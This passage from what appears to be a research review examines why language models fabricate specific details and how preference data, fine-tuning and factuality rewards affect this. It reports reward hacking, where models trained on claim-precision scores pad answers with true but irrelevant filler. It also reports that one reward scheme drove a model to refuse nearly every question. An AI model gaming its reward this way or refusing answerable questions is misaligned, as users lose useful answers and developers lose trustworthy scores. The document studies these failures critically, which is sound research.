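Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, offered people a similar choice. In one answer, ChatGPT gave false information about a recent event, and in the other it admitted that it might not know. The 71 participants made five choices each and picked the false answer 69.6% of the time, even though they had been told which one was false. Even so, some wrote that an admission of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. The result may also depend on who took part. In a second version of the experiment,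 people with a bachelor's degree mostly chose the false answer, while the much smaller groups with other levels of education mostly chose the admission.

Both studies compare an answer with an admission of doubt or ignorance. The best-known evidence on the effect of detail itself predates chatbots. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. They found that 85% of respondents thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is an error, because adding a detail can never make a statement more probable. Later experiments have reproduced it many times, although fewer people make it when asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. In 1989 Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that trivial details in a witness's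 testimony could sway mock jurors, partly because the witness seemed to have a better memory.

The Linda effect may not apply to birthdays, since 12 March fits a hydrologist no better than any other date. It applies better to invented quotations, which often match what readers already think about the speaker. Bell and Loftus's finding applies more directly to birthdays, because an exact date suggests that the writer has looked it up.

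Evidence from real ratings of chatbots is less clear. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued with how they rated 29,347 answers by 21 models from 2023. Before using the models, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. They then scored up to four answers to the same request on a scale from 1 to 100. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote them. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score.

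The researchers also counted the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, a crude measure of how many dates, figures and names an answer contains. If people took such details as a sign of accuracy, answers with more of them should have seemed more factual. The association was close to zero (0.01, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.09 for length. Both are small, but they suggest that people were more impressed by an answer's length than by its density of specifics. *Plausibility as Failure*, a much smaller study, found instead that evaluators took dense answers with many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

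Training that rewards length could produce more fabricated specifics even if raters had no interest in detail. Longer answers contain more claims, and the longer biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study also had a larger share of false ones. However, the studies differ on whether people prefer longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the shorter version when the extra length added nothing, so the earlier raters may have been rewarding the additional content.

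### Whether automatic judges notice a false detail

A preference for detail would do less harm if reward models gave false details lower scores, which they can do in easy cases. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a small test with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The reward model scored plain "Rome" highest. Adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, which is true, lowered the score a little, and so did false additions such as "The City of Love". The test used a single question about one of the best-documented cities in the world, so the error should have been easy to detect.

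*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes some false answers from models that were told to make subtle factual errors and others in which the errors arose naturally. Reward models did worst when all the false answers had natural errors. Fabricated specifics also arise naturally, which suggests that tests with planted errors overstate how well reward models catch them.

Some developers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge and give it written rules. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a rule that ranks any answer with a fabricated date, event or source below one without such flaws, whatever its length or style. A judge that could follow this rule would remove the reward for fabrication. But the rule has the judge treat implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations, and the judge could miss a made-up birthday because the date is plausible.

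Without such rules, language models acting as judges seem to prefer detail. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this "concreteness bias", a preference for answers with numbers, technical terms and citations regardless of whether they are correct. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references sway both people and these judges. This is nearly the opposite of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found for vagueness, and they tested three language models as judges too. The kind of detail may explain the difference. A citation or a figure makes an answer look well researched at a glance, while an answer that goes deeper into one aspect of a question leaves others out.

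### Learning to state facts by imitation

Models may pick up the habit of fabricating before anyone compares their answers. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning may come from people or larger models that have information the model lacks. If an example gives Ingrid Tveskog's exact birthday and the model never learned that date, the example may teach it to supply birthdays whether or not it has learned them.

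In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues looked for such an effect in Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked it thousands of simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, up to 170 times each, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

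The harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts depended on how long the model was trained. With early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on separate test questions peaks, the unknown examples made almost no difference because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all and its accuracy had fallen. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly after early stopping and 25.8% after long training. On facts it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, the figures were 95.6% and 55.8%.

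The relationship was close to a straight line. If K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown ones, then

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

Learning a new fact therefore did about as much damage as learning to produce a familiar one did good.

Later work suggests that this result, which looks like evidence for imitation, has another cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small model which countries thousands of fictional places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without the necessary information, both kinds should have reduced its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered that accuracy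 by 39 percentage points, and the codes by no more than 4. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so learning which country Bergadena is in can make the model give the wrong country for Milan.

This rules out imitation as the main cause of that damage, but imitation could still cause fabrication. Both experiments measured how often models lost facts. They could not show whether a model becomes more likely to guess about facts it never had, because a wrong answer to such a question counts the same before and after training.

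Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer unfamiliar questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their finding that these answers imitate the ones attached to unfamiliar examples in the training data. If those examples all contain confident, exact answers, the model will tend to give such answers when it has no information. By the same logic, examples that admit ignorance should teach the model to admit ignorance too.

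### Familiar examples and shorter answers

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) complicates the idea that unfamiliar facts in the examples teach models to fabricate, which implies that accurate but unfamiliar text should be bad training material. The researchers fine-tuned three older chat models on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. Training on Wikipedia text raised factual precision in seven of nine tests, although the text must have contained many unfamiliar facts. In biographies written by Mistral 7B, precision rose from 29.6% to 54.9%.

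Training on claims that the model itself had written worked even better. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict which of the model's claims were true, and they built training texts from the claims it predicted to be true. Precision for Mistral's biographies reached 76.6%. Selecting claims by checking them against Wikipedia made the training texts more accurate, but precision was lower, at 69.5%. So whether the model internally represented a claim as true mattered more than whether the claim was accurate.

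Much of the improvement probably came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to write nearly a third of them. Even training on a random selection of its own claims, most of which were presumably false, raised precision to 53.4%, almost the same as for Wikipedia. A model that writes ten claims can stick to the best-known facts. The shorter biographies also gave less information, with about 8 supported claims (76.6% of 10.5) compared with about 19 before. The probe also tended to keep shorter, less detailed claims, so part of the gain may have come from training the model to be less specific.

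In August 2026 Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on general-purpose example answers, which are closer to what developers use. They split 3,468 answers written by volunteers into claims and had another model write five questions about each factual claim. The model they planned to train, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, they removed the claim from the example. It failed on about a fifth of them. They also tried two older methods, and tested each trained model on 500 biographies:

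| Example answers used for training | Biographies declined | Supported claims in total | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Originals without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Originals without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The strictest filter raised precision most, but the model declined to write half the biographies and gave half as many supported claims. Most of the people it declined to write about were people the ordinary model had made things up about. The filter in the third row is more encouraging, because these figures imply that it cut unsupported claims by about a third while hardly changing the number of supported ones.

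This is fairly good evidence that ordinary example answers teach models, at least small ones, to state facts they don't know. Unlike in the earlier study, training on the model's own answers did not help, perhaps because nobody had shortened them or removed the false claims.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares a false exact detail with a true but vaguer one, which is the comparison that matters most for fabricated specifics. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues come closest, but their honest answer contained no information, they told people which answer was false, and they did not test reward models. No published experiment seems to have tested the direct comparison on both people and current reward models.

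It would take three versions of an answer that are identical except for one detail, such as a correct birth date, a wrong birth date and the right decade. Suppose that a reward model gives them scores of r_T, r_F and r_C, respectively, and that the correct date scores higher than the wrong one. A model whose date has a probability p of being right then gains by giving it if

p × r_T + (1 − p) × r_F > r_C, which simplifies to p > (r_C − r_F)/(r_T − r_F).

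The right-hand side is the break-even confidence under preference training. Because reward models convert differences in score into probabilities of preference, we can calculate it from how often raters would choose each date over the decade. Here are three invented cases:

| Choose the correct date over the decade | Choose the wrong date over the decade | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 50% |
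| 73% | 45% | 17% |
| 73% | 55% | None, since any guess pays |

In the second case, a model with a 53% chance of getting Tveskog's birth year right would learn to give the year, but would still do better to leave out a randomly guessed birthday. In the third, it would learn to invent the birthday too. Raters would cause this problem if they overlooked most of the errors, even if they did not prefer false dates.

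The raters should not know which date is wrong, and some of them should have time to look it up. The same applies to automatic judges. Many can now search for evidence, but this may not make them reliable. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but still gave the program a failing grade because a supposed expert had called it faulty.

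## Training a model on a factuality score, and an attempt to reproduce the gains

Developers can also have a program check each claim in an answer and use the resulting score as the reward, instead of relying on people's preferences. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Meta used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. Its answers then contained half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues trained the same model with this method and four others and found almost no improvement.

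### Meta's reward

Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and T the number of all claims (Chen and colleagues write F instead of S). The reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W,

where W is 1 if the answer beats a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is almost the same as factual precision. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also has a side effect. The second term rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. The untrained Llama model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. It is told that it need not check any facts.

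For their main model, the researchers set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Detail therefore earned no separate reward, and beating the reference answer was worth about as much as having four more of an answer's 40 claims supported.

The training had three steps:

1. A larger model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 factual questions of the kind that people might ask a chatbot.
2. For 3,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers each, reasoning at length before each one. VeriScore picked the answer with the highest precision, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners.
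3. For the other 4,000, the researchers used reinforcement learning on the reward, with four answers to each question.

VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for the third step, so the researchers built a version that takes less than five seconds.

The second step already taught some caution. The model worked from two handwritten examples. In one, the writer can't remember whether two or six demonstrators died before the Haymarket riot of 1886, so the answer says "multiple casualties". The other is about Pech Merle, a French cave with prehistoric paintings, and omits the names of the teenagers who discovered it because the writer is unsure of them. But it also reasons that the cave "might be included" in a UNESCO listing, then states as fact that it belongs to the World Heritage site in the Vézère valley. Pech Merle is not in that valley or on that list,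 so an example meant to teach caution contains a fabricated specific.

### Results on six sets of questions

Chen and colleagues tested the model on six sets of requests for long answers. AlpacaFact comes from instructions written by real users, FactBench-Hard from difficult chatbot conversations, and Factory-Hard from difficult questions that people had checked. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

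| Questions | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |
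| Average | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. A simpler method, which trained the model on a fixed set of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%.

The researchers print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Before factuality training, the model wrote that John Watts founded the hospital on 26 April 1738 and that its emergency department gets over 170,000 visits a year. It also listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. After the training, the model gave the correct founding year, 1736. It named no founder and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city without giving a figure, presumably because it couldn't recall those details.

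The gains are large, but they depend on automatic scoring. VeriScore was both the training reward and the final test, though the final test used the original version with different models. Nobody checked the answers by hand. The study also covers only one model, which was small and already a year old.

### What each part of the reward did

To separate the effects of the three terms, Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights. All figures are averages over the six sets:

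| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

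The third row has the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. This is reward hacking, or raising the score in a way its designers did not want. In an early experiment, a model's answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately trained models to pad their biographies with trivia, but here the padding resulted from the reward.

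The relevance term largely fixed this when the detail term was absent or small, but with λ at 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again. Compared with the main model, that version made 15 more supported claims per answer and six more unsupported ones, so nearly 30% of the added claims lacked support.

### Why the answers did not get shorter

Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only for precision will learn to give shorter answers, since an answer with one safe fact has the same precision as an answer with 50 correct ones. Their own precision-only run doesn't support this prediction. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 during fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised them to 30.0.

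The extra 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while ten correct claims score 0.91 and 50 score 0.98, so a model can no longer get full marks for a single safe fact. The effect is strong for very short answers but tiny for long ones. For example, 30 supported claims out of 40 score 0.732, and 45 out of 60 score 0.738.

The break-even confidence explains more. As with ordinary precision, adding a claim with probability p of being right pays if it raises the expected score:

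(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1).

The long biography of Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, has 30 supported claims out of 40, so its break-even confidence is 30/41, or 0.73. This is slightly below the 0.75 for plain precision and far above the 0.29 for F1@K with K = 64. The detail term lowers it. A supported claim adds another λ × log(32/31) to the reward, and with λ = 0.1 the condition becomes

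p × (1/42 + 0.1 × log(32/31)) > 30/(41 × 42),

which gives a break-even confidence of about 0.65. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.72.

The break-even confidence also depends on how accurate the model already is. The untrained model's average answer had 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, which put the break-even confidence at about 0.50. At the start of training, the model could raise its reward by adding claims that were more likely right than wrong, or by dropping its least likely ones. By the end of the precision-only run, the average answer had 30.0 supported claims out of 40.1, nearly the same as the Tveskog biography, and the break-even confidence had risen to 0.73. This is consistent with a model that first learns to include more of what it can recall and then becomes more selective. General truths about immigration law are likely enough to be right that adding them raises the reward at every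 stage.

For the first claim, S and T are both zero, so the break-even confidence is zero too. If we ignore the relevance term, a model with no information about someone therefore loses nothing by guessing, as under F1@K.

Other researchers have found some evidence that rewarding precision can reduce detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model using FActScore as the main factuality reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, while recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. On two other tests, recall barely changed, but the model won only about 30% of comparisons with its predecessor. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, recall on LongWiki rose to 61.6%, precision fell to 56.8%, and the model won most comparisons.

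Li and colleagues' own method rewards a model for stating facts it could already recall. They had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia and put the supported ones on a checklist. Training then rewarded answers for covering the checklist and penalized them for contradicting it. If the original model never produced Tveskog's correct birthday in eight attempts, the date would not be on the list, and guessing it would earn no credit for coverage. A second small model scored claims for truthfulness without looking anything up, so a plausible false date might still go undetected.

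With this combined reward, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2% and recall on LongWiki rose slightly. With the truthfulness score alone, precision on LongWiki rose much further, from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall dropped from 66.1% to 36.9%, the loss of detail Chen and colleagues warned about.

### The four other methods

Amatya and colleagues compared Meta's method with four others that use different scores and were designed for different kinds of question.

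Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, noted that standard rewards often encourage false claims by favouring longer and more detailed answers. They first tried training a small Llama model on biographies written with the help of a search program. These biographies had a FActScore of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% for the model's own, but the model scored 35.7% after training on them and 37.9% after training on its own text. Teaching it to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own reduced its score to 23.5%. FLAME therefore fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then trains it to prefer those with higher factual precision. Other requests, such as for stories, keep their usual training.

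*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers as good or bad using F1@100 instead of precision, and labels a sentence as good only if every claim in it is supported. These labels can conflict when the model is unsure of a claim. In the Tveskog biography, adding a doubtful date raises the expected F1@100 if the date has more than a 30/140 (0.21) chance of being supported, but if it is unsupported, the whole sentence is labeled bad.

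The other two methods were designed for short questions. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and adds points for correct formatting and for supported claims in its reasoning. Counting only the points for the answer, a model with probability p of being right averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points if it attempts a question, so declining is better whenever p is below two-thirds. For one model, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7% while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The published rates imply that it got five of the 300 test questions right both before and after training, so wrong answers fell because it guessed less.

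Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ask a model each question six times. If at least one answer is right, they count the model as having the knowledge, and if all six mean the same thing, they count it as answering honestly. They write this assessment into the question in words and also use it to set a bonus or penalty, which is added to the reward for a correct answer. A separate model then corrects the answer using passages from Wikipedia. In the published formula, however, the bonus or penalty depends only on the question, not the answer, so it gives the model no reason to decline to answer.

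### Repeating the original experiments

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each experiment as closely as they could. None reproduced in full:

| Method | Published result | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore 5.6 points above ordinary training, win rate 51.2% | 2.6 points above, win rate 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, with far more refusals |
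| Meta's method | Precision on biographies up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
| FAITH, without the search step | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Some of these failures may be due to how the methods were reproduced. For FactAlign, the researchers left out a set of general training examples, and the original paper had also found a small loss without it. A finished model that Huang and Chen released did improve on its starting point, by 2.7 points. For FLAME, the researchers had to use substitutes for the original reward models, which were not available.

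KnowRL's accuracy gain is misleading because the figure leaves out questions that the model declined. The released model declined 93.0% of 500 questions, compared with 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score nearly tripled because two correct answers out of 35 attempts is a higher rate than nine out of 449. In several of the researchers' own training runs, the model ended up refusing almost every question. We would expect this when the reward favours declining below two-thirds confidence and the model can answer few of the questions.

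### The same test for all five methods

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and gave all the models the same questions. Here are the results for 490 biographies. The last two columns count only claims that a language model considered relevant to the request:

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
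| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Meta's method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant on this benchmark. FAITH raised the precision of relevant claims by 8.9 points, but only because it answered biography requests with about three words. Meta's method raised F1@20 by 0.017, but that gain was no longer significant when the researchers set K to 23 instead of 20.

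FAITH's short answers came from fine-tuning on quiz questions with brief answers. That stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Biographies are not a fair test of the method, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues still count the short biographies against it, because Dong and colleagues present it as a general way to improve factuality. The lack of refusals is a more serious problem, since the method is supposed to encourage them. The retrained model declined none of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions and got about 95% of them wrong.

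Worryingly, Meta's method also made the model give many more wrong answers to the short questions in SimpleQA. Before this training, the model declined 81.2% of the questions and got 15.4% wrong. Afterward, it declined 41.4% and got 53.4% wrong, while correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change happened during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The fine-tuning examples may have taught the model to attempt an answer whether or not it had the information. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the trained model instead declined more often than before and gave far fewer correct answers.

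### True claims about the wrong subject

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are supported but irrelevant. When they asked a model trained with Meta's method for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it might not have any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. A request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa. The Suarez answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, while an answer containing only a statement that the model had no information would have scored zero.

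These examples came from the first version of the model, which was trained without the relevance term. A version retrained with the full reward behaved much the same. Winning the comparison with the reference answer adds only 0.1, too little to outweigh a score of 0.93 for filler.

This is good evidence that the reward can favor filler, but weaker evidence that it caused the filler in this experiment. After the full training, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler, the lowest rate among the methods that produced long answers; the highest was 46%. Leaving out irrelevant claims also reduced the untrained model's precision more than the trained model's on biographies, but the reverse was true on AlpacaFact.

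An admission of ignorance followed by filler is useless to someone who wants to know about Suarez, but it is much better than an invented life story. A claim-by-claim score wrongly ranks the filler far above the plain admission.

### How far the retraining counts against Meta

Amatya and colleagues retrained Meta's method for 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with about 3,706 in the original. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and kept the original parameters fixed. The average reward hardly changed, so the model had learned little. They accept that the result applies to a tenth of the training and doesn't settle what the full method can do. They also trained each method only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary from run to run.

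The shortened reinforcement learning doesn't explain everything. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on AlpacaFact. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the 3,000 examples that Meta had released, and precision hardly changed on either. The difference may come from how they fine-tuned the model or how they scored it. Even before training, the two groups' scores differed. Both used VeriScore on biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, but Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 25.9% and Amatya and colleagues about 35%.

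We can't conclude much from these results about the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B. Their developers may use similar rewards in training, but they rarely publish the formulas.

### Checking the scorer

Amatya and colleagues also found that changes to the scoring often mattered more than the choice of training method. For the models that wrote long answers, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact. Changing K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical text. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted exactly the same claims from fewer than half of them.

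The choice of evidence had the largest effect. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. The models' ranking also changed. Meta's method was now significantly better than the untrained model, so a researcher who had used only Wikipedia would have reported a modest success.

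Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They used the same kind of web results that VeriScore had and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. Where the two researchers gave the same verdict, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They thought the evidence supported the other 35% of the rejected claims.

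If those rates applied to every claim in the untrained model's biographies, the share of supported claims would be about 57%, not 35%. This estimate is rough, because the sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, and the two people agreed only 78% of the time. People almost always agreed that the claims the relevance filter kept were relevant, but they thought nearly half of those it removed were relevant too, so the filter probably overcounts filler.

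### Training on a score that misses true details

A scorer that rarely accepts unsupported claims but often rejects supported ones makes a good filter for fabricated specifics. It will seldom give credit for an invented birthday, but it will also often reject true details that are hard to confirm. Suppose Tveskog really joined a government committee in 1967, and the only record is a scanned report that no search engine covers. VeriScore will mark this claim as unsupported, just as it would if the committee were made up. Even if a search finds the report, VeriScore may still wrongly mark the claim as unsupported.

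This changes what a model learns from the reward. Let a be the chance that the scorer accepts a claim if it is true, and suppose that it never accepts a false one. The claim then earns credit with probability a × p, so adding it pays only if

p > S/(T + 1) ÷ a.

For the Tveskog biography, S/(T + 1) is 0.73. If the scorer would accept her nationality 95% of the time, the break-even confidence for stating it is 77%. If it would accept the date of her committee appointment 60% of the time, the formula gives 122%, so even a model certain of the date would score higher on average by leaving it out. (Both acceptance rates are invented.) The reward therefore favours details that are well documented online, which only partly overlap with accurate details.

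A model could raise its precision by replacing obscure true facts with famous ones while making just as many false claims. This complicates any claim that training has made a model more truthful. Users may not much mind losing the obscure facts, since a detail that nobody can confirm is of limited use to them.

### Reading the two studies together

Chen and colleagues' results show that training on a claim score can improve accuracy without sacrificing detail, at least according to the scorer they used. Unsupported claims halved while supported ones increased by 23%. Nobody outside Meta has yet confirmed this with a full-length training run, and the missing gain from fine-tuning is a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

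The two studies agree more closely about what goes wrong. Both found that a model can earn a high score with true statements that don't answer the question, and that precision alone can't detect this. The retraining also revealed a problem with refusals. Meta's reward gives no credit for refusing, while KnowRL's gives so much that a model can end up refusing to answer almost everything.

Neither study counted false dates, names, numbers and quotations separately, so we don't know how many of the unsupported claims that disappeared were fabricated specifics. The Bellevue answers suggest some were. A better test would be to train the model for the full 3,706 steps and have people check a sample of the dates and names it gave before and after training against sources that the scorer had not used.

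## Teaching models to give a coarser answer when unsure

The training methods that Amatya and colleagues compared mostly change which claims a model makes. A model can also keep a claim but make it less exact. In December 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, always in 1958. The year was right, but his birthday is 1 December.

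*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes using this kind of disagreement to decide how exact an answer should be. Its method, DRAG, collects several answers to the same question and has a language model write the most specific statement consistent with all of them. For Bils, that is "1958". If the answers have nothing useful in common, the output is "I don't know".

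To test this, they built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers listed from finest to coarsest. For example, the answers for where the actress Fiona Lewis was born are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. When any answer on the list counted as right, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Some of that gain is automatic, because a coarser answer is at least as likely to be true. Ordinary answers gained little from the lenient marking, which is more telling. The models could have named the county or the country, but they usually named a town and got it wrong.

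DRAG has to generate many answers every time someone asks a question. Training could teach a model to give the coarser answer straight away.

### Training on what twenty answers share

In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried this with four open models of different sizes: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The questions asked when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died. For each question, the researchers made a training example as follows:

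1. The model answers 20 times.
2. A program works out what each answer implies at coarser levels. A full date also implies a month, a year, a decade and a century, and a city implies a region, a country and a continent.
3. The program picks the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. The researchers rewrite the model's own answers to state that value and nothing finer. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value reaches the threshold, the training answer is "I don't know".

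They then fine-tuned each model on its own set of examples, plus fewer than a hundred about other facts, such as who founded a company. Nobody checked whether the shared value was true. The method therefore teaches a model to be as exact as its answers are consistent, which helps only if consistent answers tend to be true.

The training worked as intended for the film director David Lean, who died on 16 April 1991. Gemma originally answered 20 April. All 20 of its sampled answers implied April 1991, and after training it gave only the month and year. Ministral had given Judy Garland's correct birthday in 19 of 20 answers, and it still gave the full date after training.

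In a control experiment, training LFM on its own single answers, reworded but no coarser, slightly lowered its accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from training on its own text.

### What an exact day is worth

FActScore gives a correct year as much credit as a correct day when it counts a date as one claim. A model scored this way has no reason to name the day, so Yona and colleagues added a second score, informativeness. It gives full credit for the most specific correct answer, less for each coarser level, and none for a wrong answer or no answer.

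Ellinger and Groh combined the two ideas and added a penalty for errors. A correct date earns

value = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 / d),

where w is the length in years of the period that the answer names and d is one day, or 1/365 of a year. The 1,000 is the span within which a person's dates might fall before anyone answers. An exact day is worth 1, a month 0.733, a year 0.539, a decade 0.360 and a century 0.180. Declining to answer scores 0 and any wrong answer scores −1.

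Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability p of getting the day right. The year alone scores 0.539. Naming the day scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it pays only if

2p − 1 > 0.539, or p > 0.77.

The same threshold applies when the model is also unsure of the year, if p is the chance that the day is right given that the year is right. Without the penalty for errors, naming the day would be the better choice whenever p was above 54%.

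For Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, the earlier invented probabilities give these average scores:

| Answer | Chance of being right | All levels count alike, no penalty | Ellinger and Groh's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 99% | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 1930s | 89% | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 1931 | 53% | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| 12 March 1931 | 0.15% | 0.00 | −1.00 |

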